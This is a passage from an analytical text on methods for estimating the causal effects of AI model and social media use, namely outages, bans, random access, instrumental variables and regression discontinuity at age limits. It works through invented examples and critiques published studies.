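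The Stanford result could involve all three. The growing difference in daily interactions might mean that old social habits were slowly returning, so a two-week break would understate the harm of long use. It might also reflect people's temporary enthusiasm for a paid break. Following the same people through several months of abstention would help separate these effects, since distress and enthusiasm should pass while recovery continues.

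Trials that give an assistant to people who have never had one come closer to measuring the effect of adoption, but the remaining non-users are few and unusual, and a trial may end before slow harms appear. Zhao and colleagues argue that deactivation experiments will become more necessary as non-users disappear. They are right if the goal is to learn what current users would gain by stopping. But for a student who has used an assistant since learning to write, stopping can't restore an ability to work alone that the student never developed. Removing the assistant for two weeks would show how well the student copes without it, not how well the student would have written after learning without one.

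## Instrumental variables: outages, bans and uneven access

The Stanford deactivation experiment could recruit only people willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. An outage takes an assistant away from all its users, including those who would have refused that offer. But nobody controls how much an outage reduces each person's use. Some people wait for the service to return, some open a rival assistant, and some hadn't planned to use one that day.

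Economists treat an outage as an instrument, meaning that it shifts the dose, is as good as random, and affects the outcome only through the dose. National bans, access lotteries and age limits can also serve as instruments.

### A ratio of two differences

Suppose a company runs its assistant from two data centres and sends each user to one of them at random. One centre fails for most of a day. Its users average 10 minutes with the assistant that day, while everyone else averages 40. In a survey that evening, users who lost the service report turning to another person for help 2.6 times on average, compared with 2.0 times among the rest.

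The effect of one minute of use is the change in outcome divided by the change in dose:

(2.6 − 2.0) / (10 − 40) = −0.02

Thirty minutes with the assistant therefore replace 0.6 requests to other people. The top of the fraction is the intention-to-treat effect of the outage. The bottom is the first stage, which is how far the instrument changes the dose. If Z is 1 for people who had the outage and 0 for everyone else, the general formula is

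(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

A survey on an ordinary day could easily find the opposite sign, because people with demanding jobs may both use an assistant more and ask their colleagues for more help. Random assignment to data centres removes this confounding.

When researchers have background variables, or an instrument that takes many values, they usually estimate the effect by two-stage least squares. They predict each person's dose from the instrument and the background variables, then regress the outcome on the predicted dose and the same background variables. With a single yes-or-no instrument and no background variables, this gives exactly the ratio above.

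### What has to be true

The ratio has a causal meaning only under four conditions. The simplest is relevance, which means that the instrument changes the dose. An outage at four in the morning would barely change it. Researchers can check this condition if they have records of use, though several of the studies below lacked them.

Independence means that the instrument is unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome. The invented outage satisfies it because the company assigned users to data centres at random. Real servers sometimes fail because demand surges, and demand may surge in exam weeks or after alarming news, when people are more stressed anyway. Comparing an outage with the same hours on nearby days controls for the daily rhythm of use but not for the effect of alarming news.

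Exclusion means that the instrument affects the outcome only through the dose. In November 2025, a major failure at Cloudflare, which many websites rely on to deliver their pages, disrupted ChatGPT and other services at the same time. Anyone who used this outage as an instrument for ChatGPT use would also be measuring the effects of losing the other services.

Frustration can also violate the exclusion restriction. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to avoid language models for four working days and keep a diary. Participants described frustration and nervousness, and some put off tasks until the study ended. Someone who chose to use an assistant for only ten minutes would not react this way. A stress survey on the day of an outage therefore measures annoyance at losing the service as well as any effect of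 a lower dose.

Annoyance at an outage biases the result in a study of loneliness or mood, but in a study of dependence, distress at losing the assistant is part of what the researcher wants to measure. The sensible estimand in that case is the effect of the outage itself, without dividing it by the change in minutes of use.

Switching to a rival assistant causes a different error. One participant in the diary study preferred to move from ChatGPT to Grok for another perspective rather than ask a person. Suppose the users in the invented outage do the same, so their ChatGPT use falls by 30 minutes but their total AI use falls by only 10. If each minute of AI use replaces 0.02 requests for help, requests rise by 0.2. A researcher who has only ChatGPT's usage records will divide 0.2 by 30 and get a third of the true effect. This error probably grows as more people keep accounts with several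 companies.

Monotonicity, the remaining condition, means that the instrument doesn't raise some people's dose while lowering other people's. Outages come close to satisfying it. Bans are more doubtful because the publicity may tempt some people to try a chatbot they had never thought of using. These people get a negative weight in the average, and if there are enough of them, the ratio can have the wrong sign even when use harms everyone.

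### Small changes in dose

An instrument is weak if it barely changes the dose compared with the ordinary variation in use. Suppose the invented outage lasts only a few minutes and reduces average use from 40 minutes to 38, and that chance alone can shift the difference in requests for help by 0.05 in either direction. Dividing that shift by the 2-minute reduction gives an error of 0.025 requests per minute, which is larger than the effect itself. With a 30-minute reduction, the error would be less than 0.002.

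The same division magnifies the bias from any failure of exclusion. If annoyance alone makes people ask for help 0.1 more times, the estimate is off by 0.003 per minute with the long outage and by 0.05 with the short one. Weak instruments also tend to bias two-stage estimates towards the confounded slope that the researcher was trying to avoid.

The usual check is the F-statistic of the first stage, which measures how clearly the instrument's effect on the dose stands out from noise. By a convention from the 1990s, it should be at least 10. In 2022 the economist David Lee and colleagues calculated that with one instrument, the standard 95% interval is fully reliable only if F is above about 105. With enough people, F is high even when the instrument changes the dose by only two minutes, but dividing by such a small change still magnifies the bias from any failure of exclusion.

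### Which minutes the ratio averages

The calculation so far assumes that every minute has the same effect on everyone. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens showed in 1995 that when effects vary, the ratio estimates a weighted average of the effects of each step in the dose, where each step's effect is averaged only over the people whom the instrument moves across it.

Let D₀ be the dose that a person would have on an ordinary day and D₁ the dose they would have in an outage. The result for an outage is

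ratio = sum over steps j of wⱼ × (average of Y(j) − Y(j − 1) among people with D₁ < j ≤ D₀)

The weight wⱼ is the share of people whom the outage moves across step j, divided by the sum of those shares over all steps. Only people whose dose changes because of the instrument, called compliers, affect the estimate.

Suppose half of 1,000 users are light users, whose use drops from 20 minutes to none in the outage. The other half are heavy users, whose use drops from 60 minutes to 20. Average use falls from 40 minutes to 10, as before.

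| Users | Step in daily use | Users moved across it | Weight | Requests for help that the step replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 to 20 minutes | 500 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Heavy | 0 to 20 minutes | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| Heavy | 20 to 40 minutes | 500 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| Heavy | 40 to 60 minutes | 500 | 1/3 | 0.7 |

The weighted average is 0.4 requests per twenty minutes, or 0.02 per minute, the same as the earlier ratio. Heavy users are half the sample but have two-thirds of the weight, because the outage moves them across twice as many steps. Their first twenty minutes have no weight, because they kept those minutes during the outage. The estimate would be the same even if those minutes had stopped heavy users from asking anyone for help.

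### Why an outage is a short withdrawal

In the table, both potential outcomes at each step are for people who have already used the assistant for months or years. The outage changed how many minutes they spent with it on one Tuesday, but not how long ago they adopted it, how much their writing had declined, or which opinions the assistant had already shifted. The first stage is therefore zero if the dose is months of use.

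An outage identifies the effect of a brief, unexpected withdrawal among people who would have used the assistant at that time. Someone who uses an assistant for 40 minutes a day spends 14,600 minutes with it in a year. Multiplying this by −0.02 would imply that the assistant replaces 292 requests for help a year, but only if people respond to a permanent loss as they do to a brief outage. The diary study gives a reason to doubt this, because people can postpone a task until tomorrow but not forever.

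An outage also interrupts everything an assistant does, so it can't by itself isolate the effect of sycophancy. A user who loses access loses correct answers along with unwarranted praise. And when a service fails everywhere, a person's colleagues lose it too. A general outage therefore lowers other people's use, a, as well as the person's own dose, d, so the ratio mixes the two effects.

### Random access at Alibaba

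The strongest case for exclusion and independence comes from an experiment in which access is the instrument. In *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese shopping company Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 new customer service agents an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

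Access raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The dose was the daily share of an agent's chats in which the agent sent or edited a suggestion, and going from none to all raised ratings by an estimated 0.184 points. Dividing 0.042 by 0.184 gives an implied first stage of about 23 percentage points. Access had no significant effect on whether customers came back with the same problem within three days.

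Only 6.2% of agents with access used the assistant in every chat, and 17.9% never used it. Agents without access had zero use, so access moved everyone who used the assistant through the lowest doses but moved few to the highest. The 0.184 estimate therefore mostly reflects the difference between no use and modest use, extrapolated to full use.

The average also depends on which agents used the assistant most. Full use would raise ratings by an estimated 2.1 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest prior ratings and lower them by an estimated 1.5 points among the top fifth. The lowest-rated agents had more weight in the average because they used the assistant in 39.3% of their chats, compared with 18.3% for the top agents. If the top agents had used it as often as the lowest-rated ones and the loss had grown in proportion, access would have lowered their ratings by about 0.6 points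 instead of the 0.28 that Ni and colleagues found.

To test exclusion, the researchers examined agents who had access but never used it. If seeing the message box changed how people worked, these agents' results should have changed too, but there was no significant effect. The test is good but incomplete, because an agent who reads a suggestion and then types the same idea in their own words counts as having ignored it. Agents who often did this may be rare among the never-users and common among everyone else. If 0.01 of the 0.042 points came from such reading, the effect of recorded use would be 0.14, not 0.184.

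Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the experiment ended, so the unexposed comparison group existed for only four weeks.

### Outages and student learning

Researchers who can't randomise access to AI can use server outages instead. An early example is *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024), which includes a study of 113 students in two programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. The outcome was the grade on each homework question, from 0 to 1.

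Nobody recorded whether students used ChatGPT, so the researchers had the same model solve every question fifty times and measured how closely each student's code matched the nearest solution. A student's dose at each question was the sum of these similarity scores on all earlier questions. The instrument was the total time ChatGPT was down while the student worked on those earlier questions. Because it adds up outages over four or five weeks, this design comes closer to capturing a long-term dose than a study of a single outage does.

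In an ordinary regression comparing students with themselves over time, submitting code identical to ChatGPT's on one question lowered the grade on each later question by 0.02. With outages as the instrument, the loss was 0.06. By that estimate, a student whose code was 0.1 closer to ChatGPT's on each of thirty questions would score 0.18 lower on the next one, nearly a standard deviation in grades. That seems a large effect for a small increase in copying.

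The outages may also have been a weak instrument. The published first-stage F-statistics are 13.9 and 5.6, and the lower one is for past use, the dose that matters here. These figures may describe each regression as a whole and not the outages alone, in which case the instrument's strength is unknown.

Exposure to outages was not entirely random either. Lehmann and colleagues counted any outage between a student's first and last attempt at a question, so students who left a question open overnight were recorded as having more outage time. They adjusted for how long each question stayed open, but assumed a linear relationship. If those students were struggling that week, their later grades would be lower and the estimate would understate the harm. If they were unusually persistent, the estimate would overstate it.

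Few rival chatbots were available in the Netherlands at the time, but a student who lost ChatGPT might have copied a classmate's answer instead. The researchers adjusted for similarity to classmates' code, which accounts for copying that was going on anyway. But an outage may itself change that similarity, so adjusting for it creates a similar problem to adjusting for minutes in the voice experiment described earlier.

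The same paper reports two laboratory experiments, with 107 and 69 participants, in which randomly assigned access to ChatGPT had no significant effect on what people learned in 45 minutes. This doesn't contradict the classroom result, because about a quarter of the laboratory messages asked for explanations, while the classroom measure captured only copied solutions.

### Outages and herding investors

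Comparing individuals misses some harms. If a chatbot gives millions of small investors similar advice, each may do reasonably well while their combined trades move prices. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) tests for this kind of herding using 21 ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the five previous trading days, for 2,340 stocks.

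During outages, private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. Share prices also moved together less. A single common factor normally explained 17.0% of the variation in returns across the market, but only 11.4% during outages. The volatility shared across the market fell by 27.5%.

These are intention-to-treat effects. Without records of which investors used ChatGPT, there is no first stage to divide by, and He acknowledges that switching to other AI tools would make the estimates too low. A first stage would also help in judging whether the results are plausible. A 6% drop in trading by private investors seems small to account for a fall of more than a quarter in market-wide volatility, especially since institutions trade as well.

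The study has more than 1.5 million observations but only 21 events for anything that affects the whole market, so a few unusually quiet mornings among them could change the results considerably. Trading still fell when days with inflation figures or interest-rate decisions were left out, and a placebo test found no significant effect, so scheduled news is unlikely to explain the drop. The evidence about herding is more tentative.

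### Italy's ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored access four weeks later. Two teams compared Italian programmers' activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with that of programmers in nearby countries. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy.

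The results conflict. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban. Only 2.4% of these programmers make a release on a typical day, and broader measures of activity did not change significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) then replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers more than 36,000 people. There, less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in those two days. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work.

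In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 programmers for sixteen weeks and found that the ban reduced output by 6.4%. Output fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, although similar users gained in the other study. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, but the evidence for that is weaker.

The studies' different lengths could explain part of the conflict, since a few days without ChatGPT might have different effects from a month. But Bonabi and colleagues found a drop of about 8% even in the first week. The teams also used different outcomes and comparison countries, and only one country had a ban. The 2023 and 2025 papers both treat each programmer as a separate piece of evidence, although anything else that happened in Italy that April would have affected many Italian programmers together.

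The teams also disagree about whether Italians had alternatives to ChatGPT during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard remained available in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates for both that fall after the ban, and conclude that no general-purpose alternative existed. The launch dates are the better evidence on Claude and Bard, but the conclusion is too strong because Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, had opened as a preview in February 2023.

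GitHub Copilot also kept working. To see whether people switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues split the projects by whether Copilot fully supported their programming languages. Output fell by 5.2% in projects with full support and by 8.5% in the rest. They regard these figures as similar, and given the margins of error they could be. But if some people had switched, we would also expect a smaller loss in the projects with full support.

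Virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, are the most serious difficulty. Bonabi and colleagues argue that people who evaded the ban would only dilute its measured effect, and they check this using the first week, when they expect few people to have had a VPN. But Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the use of tools for getting round censorship rose within that week. They suspected that programmers lost output because they spent time evading the ban. Someone who spends Monday morning setting up a VPN and then uses ChatGPT all afternoon produces less that day with almost the same dose. That violates exclusion and makes ChatGPT look more useful than it was.

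None of these analyses measures how much ChatGPT use fell. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of Italian programmers used it and the ban stopped half of them, a 6.4% overall drop would mean that those who stopped lost 43% of their output. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Copilot helped programmers complete 26% more tasks, so losing it should reduce output by about 21%. Researchers would need the real shares to judge whether 6.4% is believable.

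### Browsing habits from before ChatGPT

Outages and bans are sudden, which helps with independence, but they are short. Studying one or two years of use requires an instrument that keeps some people's dose higher than others' for that long. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* uses what people did online in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as its instrument.

The researchers had a language model judge which activities on each website ChatGPT could perform or assist with. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet scored high, while Facebook and Netflix scored low. A household's exposure was the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on high-scoring sites. The researchers compared 42,886 households of similar age, income and location, and adjusted for the broad categories of sites the households visited.

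Each one-unit increase in log exposure raised the chance of having tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024 by 1.9 percentage points. It also raised leisure browsing between 2022 and 2024 by 0.029 log points, or about 3%. Dividing 0.029 by 0.019 gives about 1.5 log points, which means adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by roughly 4.5. Time on productive sites did not change. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT makes chores and homework faster and that people spend the time they save on leisure.

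A 4.5-fold increase is hard to believe, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.1-fold to 18-fold. The F-statistic of 104 is almost exactly at the strict threshold from 2022, so a weak instrument is not the main concern.

Exclusion is a bigger worry, because a student who spent 2021 on Quizlet may have finished school by 2024 and started watching films on the same computer, with or without ChatGPT. The researchers found no significant difference in trends between high- and low-exposure households in the year before ChatGPT's release, and the extra leisure appeared mainly in 2024, when adoption was more common. This makes a long-running trend unlikely, but it doesn't rule out changes that happened to come later, such as students finishing school in 2023.

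Even a small change of this kind could distort the estimate, because dividing by 0.019 multiplies any direct effect of browsing habits by 53. If each unit of exposure raised later leisure browsing by 1% for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be a 69% increase in leisure.

The measure of dose probably inflates the estimate too. It records only whether a household ever opened ChatGPT on a home computer, but exposure also raised the share of browsing time households spent on it. Some households that would have tried ChatGPT anyway may have used it more because of their habits, and the ratio counts any effect of that extra use as an effect of adoption. The data also leave out phones. If half of the adoption that exposure caused happened on phones, the true first stage would be 0.038, and the 4.5-fold increase would shrink to about 2.1-fold.

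## Regression discontinuity at age limits

An age limit, like an outage, prevents some people from using an assistant they would otherwise use. If a chatbot company bars everyone under 18, someone who turned 18 yesterday has access and someone who turns 18 tomorrow doesn't, although the two are otherwise much alike. A regression discontinuity study compares people just above and just below such a cutoff. It can work even if every adult uses the assistant, because people just under the age limit serve as the non-users.

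### Two lines that end at a birthday

Statisticians call the quantity that decides access, here age, the running variable. Suppose a company restricts a companion chatbot to adults, and a researcher surveys 17- and 18-year-olds whose birth dates are known. Depression scores rise by 0.1 points a month over these two years for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. People without access score 8.0 on average at their eighteenth birthday, and access immediately adds 0.5 points.

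| Comparison | Under 18 | 18 and over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over 12 months on each side | 7.4 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Averages over 3 months on each side | 7.85 | 8.65 | 0.8 |
| Fitted lines at the birthday | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

The first comparison mixes 0.5 points from access with 1.2 points from ageing. Narrowing the window to three months removes most of the effect of ageing but also most of the sample. The researcher therefore fits one straight line to the scores below the cutoff and another to the scores above it. The jump is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff birthday.

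The bandwidth is the width of the window on each side of the cutoff. A wider window includes more people, which makes the estimate more precise, but the true relationship may curve within it, and a straight line will then give the wrong value at the cutoff. Standard software picks a width that balances these two sources of error, and usually gives more weight to people nearer the cutoff. The method needs a lot of data because, if ages are evenly spread, estimating the line's value at the cutoff takes about four times as many people as estimating an average with the same precision.

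The jump measures the effect of access only if nothing else would have made average outcomes change abruptly at the cutoff. Nobody can observe how new 18-year-olds would have fared without access, but Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, list checks that can expose a problem, though passing them all does not prove a study is right. Background characteristics, such as parents' income, should not jump at the cutoff, and neither should the number of people at each age. Outcomes should not jump at an artificial cutoff, such as seventeen and a half. The result should be similar with a different bandwidth and with the people closest to the cutoff removed.

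### Sharp and fuzzy cutoffs

A design is sharp if everyone gets what the rule prescribes, and fuzzy if some people don't. Age limits online are nearly always fuzzy, since some 17-year-olds get in and many adults have no interest. The jump in the outcome is then an intention-to-treat effect, and the jump in use is the first stage. The effect of use is

(jump in outcome at the cutoff) / (jump in use at the cutoff)

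If daily use rises by 10 minutes at age 18 and depression rises by 0.5 points, the estimated effect is 0.05 points per minute. This ratio is calculated as in the outage example, with being over 18 as the instrument, so it applies only to compliers and needs the same exclusion condition.

Cattaneo and Titiunik use a study of 156,028 emergency patients to show how a weak rule makes estimates less precise. The study tested whether the contrast dye used in some scans damaged kidneys. Doctors usually ordered such a scan if a blood test exceeded a threshold. Crossing the threshold changed a measure of kidney function by −0.1 units (95% interval −1.2 to 1.1), and the estimated effect of the scan itself was −0.4 units (−4.9 to 4.0). The widths of the two intervals imply that crossing the threshold changed the chance of a scan by only about 26 percentage points. Dividing by that change to estimate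 the scan's effect made the margin of error almost four times as large.

### Drinking at 21

The legal drinking age in the United States shows how the design can measure harm when an age limit changes behavior. In *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, Carpenter and Dobkin (2009) found that the number of days on which people drink jumps by 21% at the twenty-first birthday, and the death rate by 9%. Dividing 9 by 21 gives 0.43, so 10% more drinking days mean about 4.3% more deaths.

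The causes of death fit this explanation. In their 2007 working paper, Carpenter and Dobkin reported jumps of 14% in motor vehicle deaths, 30% in alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths, and 15% in suicides. DeSimone's *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age* later found only a small and insignificant jump in the placebo outcome, deaths with no mention of alcohol. The jump in suicides had shrunk substantially since the financial crisis, so even a well-established discontinuity can change over time.

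The 4.3% estimate is less reliable than the 9% estimate because it depends on attributing every extra death to extra drinking days. People who turn 21 may also drink more in an evening, or drink in bars and drive home. An age limit on a chatbot would have the same problem if new adults got longer conversations and a model with fewer safeguards on the same day.

A null result can also be informative if the first stage is large. Bacolod, Cunha and Shen (2017), in *The Impact of Alcohol on Mental Health, Physical Fitness, and Job Performance*, studied US Army soldiers, whose likelihood of drinking rose by 75% at 21. Depression, suicidal thoughts, fitness and misconduct did not change meaningfully. Because drinking rose so much and the estimates were precise, this is evidence that legal access did little immediate harm on those measures.

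The first-stage estimate, a 75% increase in drinking at age 21, may be too high, though. Only about 13% of soldiers under 21 reported drinking, in a health assessment that can affect their careers. If soldiers also become more willing to admit drinking when they turn 21, the true increase is smaller. Teenagers below a chatbot's age limit might likewise deny using it.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

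Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (*BMJ*, 2026), Barnes, Hall and colleagues surveyed 436 adolescents just before the law took effect and 408 of them about three months later. More than 85% of the under-16s still used at least one restricted platform, mostly through their own accounts.

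The researchers found no jump at 16 in either measure of use (P was 0.60 or higher for both). For daily use, the estimated jump was −5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −92 to 83. An interval that wide is consistent with the ban having almost eliminated daily use among 15-year-olds or having had no effect.

The confidence interval is so wide because only 49 adolescents below the cutoff and 38 above it fell within the bandwidth of about seven months. Barnes and colleagues had planned for 80% power to detect a 45-point difference, which was optimistic for a new law with weak enforcement. Their calculation also assumed 450 people aged 14 to 17, but they recruited 12- to 16-year-olds, many of whom fell outside the bandwidth. Given the noise in their data, an estimate would have had to be about 100 points, the largest difference possible, to be statistically significant. They acknowledge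 that the study was underpowered.

Simple averages from the same survey suggest that the law may have had some effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, a fall of about 17 points relative to the older group. A rough 95% interval, treating the two surveys as separate samples, runs from 4 to 30 points. This is weaker causal evidence than a clean jump at the age limit would be, because half of the difference comes from the older group's increase, which the ban doesn't obviously explain, and use among 12- and 13-year-olds hardly changed although the law covers them too.

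Even a precise finding that an age limit does not change use would not show whether the product is harmful. Suppose social media raises users' depression scores by 2 points, and the law stops only 5% of 15-year-olds near the cutoff from using it. Average scores would then differ by 0.1 points at 16, and a survey of a few hundred people could not distinguish that from the zero difference expected if social media were harmless. With no first stage, depression scores would not jump at the cutoff however harmful social media was, and the fuzzy ratio would be zero divided by zero. The soldiers' result was informative about harm because their drinking did change.

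In an editorial summarised by BMJ Group, Amrit Kaur Purba argues that widespread circumvention also makes it hard to judge what a ban could achieve if companies enforced it.

### Age groups and classmates

*Why Bans Fail*, a working paper by Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), appears to contradict the *BMJ* study. The researchers surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026. In the week before the survey, 63.8% of the 14- and 15-year-olds had used a banned platform, compared with 87.1% of the older group. The researchers conclude that about 27% of the banned teenagers complied, since 63.8 is 27% lower than 87.1.

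That figure compares whole age groups, like the first row of the table about the invented chatbot. The results by single year of age allow a rough estimate of the jump.

| Age | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a banned platform in the past week | 57% | 68% | 81% | 87% | 91% |

If each age group is placed at the middle of its year, a line through the two banned ages reaches 74% at the sixteenth birthday, and a line through the other three starts at 79%. The jump is about 5 points, compared with a 23-point difference between the age groups. The margin of error is roughly 16 points either way if the ages were equally represented, so the two studies don't really conflict about the jump.

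They do conflict about the level of use. In the *BMJ* study, 89% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform in the past week, far above Bursztyn and colleagues' 63.8%. This may be partly because Barnes and colleagues recruited some participants through social media advertisements. Dishonesty is a less likely explanation, because Bursztyn and colleagues got a similar figure, 64.5%, with a survey technique that lets people answer without revealing their own behaviour, though respondents often misunderstand such techniques.

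The ban could have had a large effect even if the jump at 16 is small. Before the law, 98% of the 14- and 15-year-olds in the *BMJ* sample used a restricted platform, and use among American teenagers in the Chicago survey hardly varied with age. The steep rise in use from 14 to 15 in Australia may be partly a result of the ban itself. On average, 14-year-olds said that 1.1 of every 10 classmates were 16 or older, and 15-year-olds said 3.8. If teenagers with older classmates are more likely to stay on the platforms, the ban's effect fades gradually before 16, and a comparison at the birthday misses most of it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest this explanation but say that they can't establish it with their data.

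Their other answers also suggest that peers influence compliance. Banned teenagers said on average that they would comply if 68% of people their age did, and 44% of all respondents thought that those who complied were less popular, while 5% thought they were more popular. The researchers predicted that compliance would fall. The revised version, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), puts compliance at about 25% four months after the law took effect and about 5% after six months. A study of mental health that started in the sixth month would have had almost no difference in use to analyze.

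### Age limits on AI in late 2026

Character.AI's limit is the closest AI counterpart to the Australian law. According to Fortune (2025), the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and cap them at two hours a day until then. Teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with characters, according to a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Turning 18 therefore changes access to only one activity on one service, and a 17-year-old who wants an AI companion can look for one on another service.

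A study would need to be very large. Suppose 10% of 17-year-olds would use the chats and the rule stops half of them, so use jumps by 5 percentage points at 18. If the chats raised users' PHQ-9 depression scores by a clinically meaningful 5 points, the population average would jump by 0.25 points. With a standard deviation of 6, a researcher would need at least 70,000 people within the bandwidth to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Sampling only people who had used Character.AI before the rule would make the jump in use larger and greatly reduce the sample needed.

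In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belong to minors, from signals such as how long an account has existed and when it is active. People with those accounts can still use ChatGPT, but with stricter limits on content such as sexual or violent role play. Time spent on ChatGPT might not change at 18, so the dose in a study of this cutoff would be the kind of conversation rather than the amount of use.

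Companion chatbot laws have so far created a smaller difference at age 18 than Character.AI's own policy did. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. A reminder after three hours reaches only people with very long sessions. The law also requires measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors. New York's law requires reminders for users of all ages, so it creates no cutoff at 18.

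New York City has barred generative AI tools for students through eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year, which creates a cutoff between eighth and ninth grade (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The policy bans companion chatbots in every grade, so the cutoff can't be used to study them. Because the city mostly assigns grades by year of birth, a researcher could use birth date as the running variable. A child born on 31 December 2012 would normally be in ninth grade in 2026–27, and a child born a day later in eighth.

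Little changes between them, however. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total, which leaves about 300,000 in high school. At most 50,000 can join the city's five AI pilots. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists expected use of 15 to 45 minutes a week, depending on the pilot. Even if every place were filled and every participant used AI for 45 minutes a week, the pilots would add only 7.5 minutes a week for the average high school student. Some career programmes also use AI, and all high school students take two 45-minute lessons about it, but students on both sides of the cutoff can use ChatGPT at home.

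Samuels says the school system is developing a limited evaluation of the pilots. Because schools apply to take part, comparing pilot classes with others would reintroduce ordinary confounding. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. The moratorium therefore creates no cutoff between grades. Klein also reports that such bans are very difficult to implement technically because AI is becoming part of so many other tools.

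### Other changes at the same age

Other things usually change at the same birthday as an age limit. In Australia, 16 is the age of consent in most states and the age at which people can get a learner's licence or move on from compulsory schooling. Any of these could alter how much time teenagers spend online. Barnes and colleagues also found that socioeconomic status jumped at 16 in their sample. This is a failed check, but it may be due to chance because the sample was so small.

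At 18, people in many countries can vote, sign contracts, gamble and buy alcohol. If new adults drink more and become more depressed as a result, researchers studying Character.AI's age limit, which is also 18, would wrongly attribute that depression to the chatbot.

Changes that happen around a birthday but not on it are less likely to bias the estimate. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use*, a study of fatally injured drivers, concludes that leaving education or starting full-time work is unlikely to explain the rise in alcohol use at 21 because the rise is so sharp. Students graduate in the same month whether they were born in March or September, so graduation can change the slope of the age trend but doesn't cause a jump at the birthday.

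A cutoff between school grades doesn't have this protection. The New York child born on 31 December has moved to a high school, with new teachers and classmates, and is among the youngest there, while the child born a day later is among the oldest in eighth grade. The city also recommends a limit of 45 minutes of individual screen time a day through eighth grade, but none for later grades. New York's annual state tests in English and mathematics also end at eighth grade, so the two children don't take the same exams.

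### False ages and guessed ages

In the Chicago survey, the most common workarounds included false birth dates (44%) and accounts borrowed from parents or older siblings (42%). While Character.AI was still phasing out teenagers' chats, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a fake age.

The harm that lying about age does to a study depends on where the researcher gets people's ages. Lying only weakens the first stage if birth dates come from school or health records, but it can produce a false effect if ages come from company accounts. Suppose that 30% of the accounts listed as just over 18 belong to younger people who lied to keep their chats. If they average 60 on a loneliness scale and everyone else averages 50, loneliness will appear to jump by 3 points at 18, even if chatbots have no effect on it. A pile-up of accounts just above 18 would reveal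 the problem, but teenagers who claim to be 25 would not show up near the cutoff.

Stricter age checks should produce a larger first stage. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the UK doesn't accept a simple declaration of age for pornography sites. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that access to such sites fell by 30% to 50% after the checks began. Some of that fall may come from adults who refused to prove their age or from people using VPNs.

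Regression discontinuity is harder to use when companies guess age from behaviour. Character.AI's system classifies users partly by the type of characters they choose to chat with, according to techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Users' taste in characters doesn't change abruptly at 18, so if a company relied on behaviour alone, access would rise gradually from perhaps 16 to 20, with no jump at 18.

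An age classifier can have good overall accuracy and still be unreliable near the cutoff. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, used a language model to identify Reddit posts by teenagers aged 13 to 17. The model was right about 91% of the time but missed 26% of the teenagers' posts. A company has more data than a single post and may do better, but the people closest to 18 will still be the hardest to classify, and the design depends on them.

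The company's estimate of the chance that a user is a minor could serve as the running variable instead of actual age. If the company restricts everyone whose estimate exceeds some threshold, researchers could compare people just either side of it, whatever their true age. They would need estimates from before the restriction, because losing the chats changes the behaviour used to produce the estimates. The result would apply to people whose age is hard to guess.

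### Harms that build up after the birthday

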